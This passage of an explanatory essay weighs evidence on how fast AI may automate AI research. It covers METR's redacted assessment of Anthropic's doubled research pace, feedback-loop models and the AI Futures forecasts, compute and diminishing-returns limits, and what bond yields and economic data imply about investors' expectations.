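Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

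Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and there are some reasons to do so. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't otherwise pay for the work, and METR kept control of its conclusions. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities research, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

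Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast, because AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI alone makes it about 1.24 times as fast, and if progress is 3 times as fast, AI alone makes it 2.6 times as fast. Uncertainty about the total acceleration therefore matters more for a forecast than whether AI's share is 80% or 70%.

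The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it is less sure about everything else. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributed, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

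Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute so that they can test their additional ideas. Some of the acceleration then comes from the extra experiments.

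In Greenblatt's formula, if labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of their combined effect, measured in logarithms. If METR's 80% consists of both labor and compute, labor's share is 55% of that, or 44% of the whole acceleration.

This is a good reason not to treat the 80% as the effect of AI labor alone. But if Anthropic bought the computing power because AI had made it more useful, AI is still an indirect cause. The distinction matters most for forecasting what would happen if growth in computing power slowed, because AI labor would then speed up progress less.

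### Working backward to researchers' productivity

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' productivity by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's result. She didn't work on the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

To double the pace of capability progress without extra training compute, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and figures from Ho and colleagues give 2.8. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses 2 to 3. She then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labor has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times.

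New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now need about a tenfold uplift to keep up the doubled pace. This is roughly as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. She stresses that it is not the same as giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

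In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate. The polls are weak support for it, though, because staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack and METR itself treated the results as very loose evidence. Respondents may also have been thinking of speed rather than value. Kwa's estimate from code output was much lower, about 2.5 times, but it covered an earlier quarter and counted only help with coding. If his figure were still right in October, AI labor alone could not have doubled the pace of progress under any of these formulas.

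Anthropic's policy commits the company to recognizing "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it.

The measured speedup depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI began to help. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure is a 1.67-fold increase by Anthropic's.

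METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. So far it mostly helps people do research, such as by letting them try experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. Researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" of more independent work. The assessment led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

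## Models of what happens when AI research is automated

METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but this finding covers one company in late 2026. To forecast a date from it, a forecaster has to estimate how the pace will change as better AI does more of the research and that research produces better AI. Progress could keep speeding up, or something could slow it down. Several people have built mathematical models of this feedback loop. Their dates for AI that can take over AI research differ a good deal because nobody has reliably measured how quickly good ideas run out or how much research is possible without more computing power.

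### The feedback loop in one equation

Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms, measured by how much its AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labor. A simple model is:

growth rate of A = k × L^a / A^b

Here k is a constant, a is how much extra labor helps when the number of chips stays the same, and b is how much harder each improvement makes the next one. While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, better algorithms let the same chips do more research, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives:

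growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

If a is greater than b, progress speeds up as the algorithms improve. If a is less than b, the algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Take a = 0.55, the value in Greenblatt's formula, and suppose that the first doubling of A takes four months.

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.55 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4 months | 4.8 months |
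| Fifth doubling | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 21 months | 40 months | 8 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about 1,000. When b is 0.3, the doubling times shrink so fast that A would become infinite after 25 months, so real algorithms would have to reach some limit before then.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* uses past growth rates to estimate which case applies. If progress has been steady, a/b equals the number of times algorithmic efficiency has doubled for each doubling of research labor. The paper finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, so a/b is probably above 1. If so, the first AI able to fully automate AI development could produce much better systems within months, even with no new chips.

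But past researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments, and the paper counts fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles to an explosion. Suppose that algorithms doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once and their computing power doubled twice. If we attribute all the progress to the added researchers, a/b is 2. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power, b is (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2)/2, or 0.725, and a/b is only 0.76. The same history then implies that progress would fade once the supply of chips stopped growing.

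### Davidson's compute-centric model

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model also covers the years when AI does only some of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as an update of Cotra's biological anchors that adds the feedback loop. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

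Partial automation helps little at first because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose AI does some of the tasks in a project instantly, while people take as long as before over the rest. If AI does 20% of the work, the project goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the speed-up therefore comes near the end, and a forecaster who watches only the early stages could easily underestimate it.

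### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about how automated research might lead to superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and his co-author Scott Alexander is a blogger. The story has two endings, one in which AI companies race and one in which they slow down. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

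The scenario depends on coding agents that become good enough to speed up research and then "mature into research agents with better experimental understanding" (Interconnects, *State of play of AI progress*). It draws on two separate forecasts. The first is for when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this happens in March 2027. The second, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), starts from that date and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Its median is about a year, with wide error margins, assuming no increase in training compute.

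The forecast of the superhuman coder drew the most criticism. It relied partly on METR's time horizons, and in one version of the model each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of this curve. Whatever the horizon is today, it becomes infinite after ten times as long as the first doubling takes, so the model can give an early date almost regardless of how capable current AI is.

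For example, suppose the first doubling takes four months. An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour reaches a working month (167 hours) after about 22 months. An AI that starts with a horizon of one second, 3,600 times shorter, reaches it only 13 months later. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the second AI would take 47 months longer than the first. Titotal also argued that the data were far too sparse to favor this curve over others.

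Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, accepted and corrected some specific errors but defended the curve's general shape. An AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches, and someone able to manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. That is a good argument that the curve eventually bends upward, but it doesn't show that the bend has already begun or that 10% is the right amount. Lifland himself hadn't fully trusted the model. Its date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own median was 2030, and in 2026 he judged that 2030 had been the better forecast.

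### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its inputs are forecasts of computing power and of the number of human researchers, and an estimate of how close AI is to automating coding. It simulates thousands of possible futures, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range the forecaster chooses.

The simulation goes through three stages. AI first automates coding, which lets researchers run more experiments. It then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In the last stage, AI does the research, and progress comes mainly from the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

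Research taste matters so much because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and a researcher with better taste learns more from each one. By August 2026 the forecasters thought the best human researchers' taste was worth roughly four times as much as a typical researcher's. They disagreed more about how fast AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable. On the model's scale, Kokotajlo put this rate at 3, Brendan Halstead at about 2.7 and Lifland at 2.3. These figures are based mostly on judgment, although Lifland raised his after seeing results from an early test of AI's research taste.

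The group forecasts three main milestones:

- **Automated coder (AC):** an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

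The definitions of AC and SAR compare a company that has only AI with one that has only people. A company could therefore reach either milestone and still employ people who do useful work.

### The revisions of 2026

People often quote the group's dates without the milestone, which makes its changes of mind hard to follow.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Kokotajlo | AC | Median late 2029 |
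| Before the April 2026 update | Lifland | AC | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The April changes came mainly from METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) adopted METR's revised data and added three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while Lifland chose 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That further change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so a good part of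 his revision came from an impression of one model rather than from a measurement.

The choice of a required horizon had always been a weak point, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite length does. In August the group gave most weight to a different method, based on coding uplift. A company with no help from AI has an uplift of 1, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1, which the simplest version of the method assumes will grow exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that:

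- AI currently made coding 2 times as fast
- uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months
- an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in about May 2028. If current uplift were 1.2, close to the result of METR's second trial taken at face value, AC would arrive in May 2029. If uplift minus 1 doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, AC would arrive in November 2027. The new method defines the threshold for AC more clearly than time horizons do, but its estimate of current uplift comes from the kind of self-reports that METR's first trial found misleading.

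All the forecasts since August assume AI development will go as fast as is technically possible. They don't allow for a treaty, a new law or a pause by the companies, so they should predict earlier dates than a forecast of what will actually happen.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's 80% share of it to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (This is close to 2^0.8, which divides the acceleration logarithmically; dividing it linearly gives 1.8.) They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

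They responded by trying several simpler methods alongside the model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
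| A simple model by Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Median February 2027 |

The July date from the ECI method is based on the assumption that AI wasn't meaningfully automating research a year earlier. The December date is instead based on the staff's reports of uplift, taken at face value.

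For the last row, Lifland and colleagues left the August model unchanged and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these runs reached SAR by February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line method's date because AI in these runs typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and because the model lets automation speed up later progress. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

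Two data points like these are consistent with very different futures. If the speed-up keeps growing by 0.5 every six months, AI progress will be 2.7 times as fast by November 2027. If the part of the speed-up above 1 keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, as it did when it went from 0.2 to 0.7, progress will be nearly ten times as fast by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates dramatically. He thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely.

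The method based on Anthropic's task data has a similar problem. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those figures reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve, the usual choice for a share that can't exceed 100%, reaches 90% in February 2027. Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, falls between the two. It has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research plausibly close to full automation by the end of the year.

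OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says the automated researcher would work under human supervision, which sounds less demanding than SAR. Yet the target date is about a year after the filtered model's median for SAR, even though OpenAI has an incentive to sound confident.

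### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached a similar conclusion without a detailed simulation. She had estimated that researchers at Anthropic would need roughly a tenfold uplift to sustain the doubled pace of progress. She thinks it reasonable to expect this uplift to keep growing as AI improves, so that progress compounds. Her article's subtitle reads "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", or by about November 2027.

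Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and says that substantially higher or lower values are plausible. Her argument shows what follows if the present trend continues to feed itself. Someone who expects the trend to stall can accept every step before that assumption.

The time left until superintelligence depends on whether the speed-up in AI research compounds. Suppose superintelligence is six years away at the old pace of research. At a steady doubled pace, it is three years away. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it is less than 20 months away, and if the pace doubles every six months, it is 14 months away. Linch (2026) draws the same distinction in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, arguing that superhuman AI could come as early as 2028 or 2029 if the speed-up was a single jump, but that 2027 becomes increasingly plausible if the speed-up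 continues.

Anthropic's own figures make it hard to judge whether the uplift is tenfold. If Claude did 26% of researchers' former work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach a factor of ten, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast with Claude's help. The 26% is for August and the uplift estimate is for October, by which time Claude may have led much more of the work. Still, a tenfold uplift requires AI to help greatly with nearly everything researchers do.

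### Limits from computing power

An AI that thinks of a hundred times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. How much this slows research depends on whether extra thought can replace some of the experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, where it can, ten times as much research labor makes algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes them improve 13 times as fast. But if a fifth of a research project's time goes to experiments that nobody can shorten or skip, no amount of labor can make the project more than five times as fast. The two assumptions give similar results for small speed-ups, so it's hard to tell from 2026 evidence which is right.

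AI labor also needs chips. Patel reports that the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. By November, according to Udinmwen, some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. The loop in the equation depends on better algorithms, which make a fixed number of chips more productive. Some of the recent growth in AI labor has instead come from giving agents more computing power, which a company can't increase sevenfold every summer. If the share of chips going to agents levels off, uplift will probably grow more slowly than the extrapolations assume.

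Patel thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate. AI has been very good at well-defined mathematical problems, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, but it hasn't shown much ability to invent new theories. Mathematicians want theories, while AI companies mostly want whatever makes their models better, even if nobody understands why. On this view, much of the progress in AI comes from patiently combining known ideas, which suits current systems. This is plausible, but failed attempts use up more time and money in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can often check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may take days on expensive chips.

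METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence against a barrier in the next year. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen at ten times the old pace, because parts of the process that now take little of anyone's time could become the slowest.

### Limits from harder ideas

Diminishing returns could slow the loop even if limited computing power doesn't. The exponent b in the equation represents this effect, which Cotra's tenfold estimate already includes. Human researchers have kept up the pace so far because companies have hired more of them and bought more chips.

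One year of fast progress is only weak evidence about the value of b. Suppose AI has just made it worthwhile to try thousands of small improvements that researchers had never found time for. Progress would speed up while they worked through the backlog, then slow down when it ran out. The first year would look much like the start of an explosion. How much the speed-up grows over the following year should be more informative, because a self-sustaining loop wouldn't run down the way a backlog would.

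Naam argues that real-world task data from OpenAI and Google contradict all forecasts based on rapid automation. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as his estimates for both companies. But a large uplift doesn't require long horizons, since a researcher can get much more done by handing over dozens of short tasks and checking the results. The data are a stronger objection to a forecast date for SAR, because AI that works without people has to handle long, messy projects.

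### One company's partly redacted data

Most of the six methods in the table of November forecasts rely on evidence about Anthropic, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The data on self-reported uplift and on task automation both come from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. If this evidence overstates Anthropic's progress since October 2025, several of the methods are wrong in the same direction.

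METR's estimate is uncertain enough to change the conclusion substantially. AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range, and about 1.3 on the estimate that includes other developers' models. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If the low end is right, AI is contributing about as much as Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, predicted, and no drastic revision is needed.

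The true figure may be higher. METR had seen the redacted evidence when it settled on a factor of two, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before the report. Anthropic's estimate isn't independent, since it comes from the same company and probably from some of the same data, but it makes a simple mistake by METR less likely.

### A result the model had thought unlikely

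Filtering the August model to runs with a speed-up of 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact, so a noisy measurement has a large effect on the forecast. If the model's 4% was a reasonable starting point, the odds against a speed-up of at least 1.7 were 24 to 1. To make the odds even, METR's finding would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. METR thought 1.3 was possible, so its evidence is probably weaker than that. If the finding were only 5 times as likely, the probability would rise from 4% to 17%.

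The group reasonably answers that the 4% no longer deserves much trust. A model can give an event a low probability because the event is unlikely or because the model leaves something out. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors, including in the model's settings and structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

But that answer also weakens the February 2027 date. The runs that pass the filter use the same equations as the ones that failed, with unusual settings that happened to produce a large speed-up by November. If the real cause of the speed-up was something missing from the model, those runs match it by accident and may be wrong about everything after it. The group had seen in *AI 2027* how much one doubtful curve can contribute to an early date, and a filter that keeps only a small fraction of runs can have the same effect. The simpler extrapolations are cruder, but they don't depend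 on the part of the model that failed, so their range of mid-2027 to mid-2028 seems a better summary of what the trends imply if nothing interrupts them.

The authors' own forecasts are less extreme than the filtered median. They expect SAR in 2027 and give at most a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The chance of an interruption accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, so he takes the possibility of an explosion within a few years seriously but thinks it unlikely.

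## Evidence from markets and the wider economy

Most of the late-2026 forecasts of automated AI research depend on data from Anthropic. Financial markets and national statistics provide evidence from outside the AI industry. Long-term interest rates partly reflect what investors expect over the coming decades, and data on output and jobs show how much AI has changed the economy so far.

### Why advanced AI should raise interest rates

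A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real rates would be high, whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. The argument uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

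r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extra 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

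The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as AI that causes either economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction. This is much narrower than Karnofsky's definition.

Investors don't know when such AI will arrive, but a shortcut shows how their uncertainty affects rates. After extinction, or many years of 30% growth, an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to its owner. A bond that pays out in T years is therefore valuable mainly in futures where transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. If investors put the chance of arrival at P, the bond loses about a fraction P of its value, and its yearly rate rises by roughly:

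−ln(1 − P) / T

The full model gives similar results:

| What investors believed at the start of 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra's 2022 forecast) | 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Some evidence supports both halves of the theory. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. But nobody has data on how rates respond to a risk of human extinction.

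### What long-term rates imply

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years and not a high chance within 30 to 50. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made a similar argument but relied partly on the one-year rate, which is poor evidence because someone lending for one year has little reason to care what happens in 2035.

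Rates have since risen a lot. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected government bonds reached 2.97% in July 2026, the highest since the Treasury brought them back in 2010, according to Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026). TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reported almost the same yield at an auction in August. The ten-year real yield, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

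If AI caused the whole rise in rates, the increase of about 1.4 points in the 30-year rate implies, under the shortcut, a roughly one-in-three chance of 30% growth or extinction within 30 years. The ten-year rate implies a chance of about 12% within ten years, or nearer 18% after allowing for fast growth having less time to make people rich. So even on this generous assumption, investors as a group don't expect explosive growth soon.

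But AI probably didn't cause the whole rise. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields also jumped after the American tariff announcements of 2025 and after the start of the war with Iran. Government borrowing matters too, and it is much larger than borrowing by the big technology companies. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government's deficit for the year was about $1.9 trillion.

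AI companies' borrowing can push up interest rates even if nobody expects 30% economic growth. Borrowing raises the demand for savings, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument concerns a fall in the supply of savings. A company may borrow to build data centers because it expects good profits from an ordinary technology, and even that expectation may be wrong.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames deficits for the rise. When AI stocks fell in early November 2026, shorter-term yields fell too, but the yield investors expected for the decade starting ten years later did not. One week is a small sample, though. A fall in that longer-term yield wouldn't have settled the question either, since investors often buy government bonds for safety when stocks fall, as they did in October, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI*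 (2026).

### Can investors act on short timelines?

Someone who expects transformative AI soon can bet that bond prices will fall, but the bet pays off only if other people come to agree before the investor is either dead or too rich for the winnings to matter. Such investors could instead save less, but there are too few of them to affect the world's supply of savings. They may also prefer AI stocks, which offer larger gains if AI succeeds. On this view, long-term rates mostly reflect the expectations of ordinary savers, few of whom have thought about AI timelines.

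Chow and colleagues reply that rates should rise well before AI arrives, unless progress is so sudden that investors can't react in time. Events since 2022 partly support them. When rates rise by 1.4 points, a bond fund with a duration (price sensitivity to rates) of 20 years loses about 28% of its value. Anyone who bet against such bonds at the end of 2022 could therefore have made money by 2026, before the costs of holding the bet. That profit wouldn't be proof that they were right about AI, since deficits would have produced the same result.

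### How bonds react to new AI models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by studying how yields moved around 30 model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. According to the argument above, yields should instead rise on good news about AI.

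They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. The overall result is moderately strong. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%.

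Taken literally, their simplest model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for investors to react to better AI in either of these ways, and there are several other explanations:

- Workers may save more because they fear losing their jobs.
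- The gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people, who save a large share of their income.
- Higher tax revenue from AI-driven growth may make government debt safer.

Nicholas Decker argues that AI could also encourage saving by improving what money can buy (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, 2025). For example, someone who expects a treatment for aging to go on sale in ten years has a good reason to save for it.

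The fall in yields may not be a response to AI progress in general. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose by about 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The total effect of AI releases, including these, was hard to distinguish from zero.

Two other analyses found that interest rates fell around AI releases, even though rates have risen overall. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the neutral rate, which is the real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.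 The investment firm PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, found a larger fall of about one point over 43 release days. About half of the fall in long-term yields came from a drop in the extra return investors demand for locking up their money, which Christensen and Rudebusch try to exclude from their estimates.

These results make low interest rates weaker evidence for long timelines. If investors respond to moderately good AI news by saving more, rates could stay low while expectations for AI rise. This effect is less likely to hide a widespread expectation of 30% growth. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin still thinks rates are strong evidence that investors don't expect such growth soon, but says it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors expect 5% growth.

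### Output, investment and jobs in late 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. This is evidence against a large effect of AI on the whole economy so far, but a moderate effect could be hard to detect. If AI halved the time needed for 10% of all work, output per hour would rise by about 5%. Spread over five years, that is about one percentage point a year, which other changes in productivity could easily mask.

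U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* attributes the latest upward revision partly to business investment fueled by AI. But GDP includes the cost of building a data center whether or not anyone finds a good use for it. If the center costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for imported chips, building it adds $4 billion to GDP. Investment is therefore evidence of how much companies are willing to bet on AI, but only later output can show whether they were right to do so.

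HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put unemployment at 4.0%. So AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, but low unemployment doesn't show that AI can't do people's jobs. Companies may hire fewer people before they lay anyone off, and hiring had stalled. Workers whose tasks AI takes over may also move to other work. Over the past year, AI agents got much better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index without a comparable change in employment.

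The price of computing power might give an earlier signal. Chip rental prices have usually fallen about 30% a year, but in spring 2026 Todd reported a 30% rise over four months in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost about $2 an hour to rent, could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace a person paid $50 an hour, companies would be willing to pay far more than $2 for the chip. A sustained rise would suggest AI labor is becoming more valuable, although a chip shortage could also cause it.

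### The case for slow transformation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own obstacles, so a better model doesn't immediately change how a hospital or a bank works.

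One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Where mistakes are dangerous, organizations have to test a system in real conditions, learn how it fails and change their procedures. Smarter AI might help, but it can't always speed up patients, regulators or experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it assisted with at most 3.5% of work hours. Adoption has grown since, but people can still count as users while doing most of their work without AI.

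Many economists add that tasks AI can't do will limit economic growth, just as they limit the speed of a partly automated research project. If AI does half of all work at no cost, but people get no faster at the other half and the economy needs both in fixed proportions, output at most doubles. Doubling over 20 years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, and doubling over five years would add about 15. Both are well below 30%, and even 15 points would require companies to reorganize very quickly.

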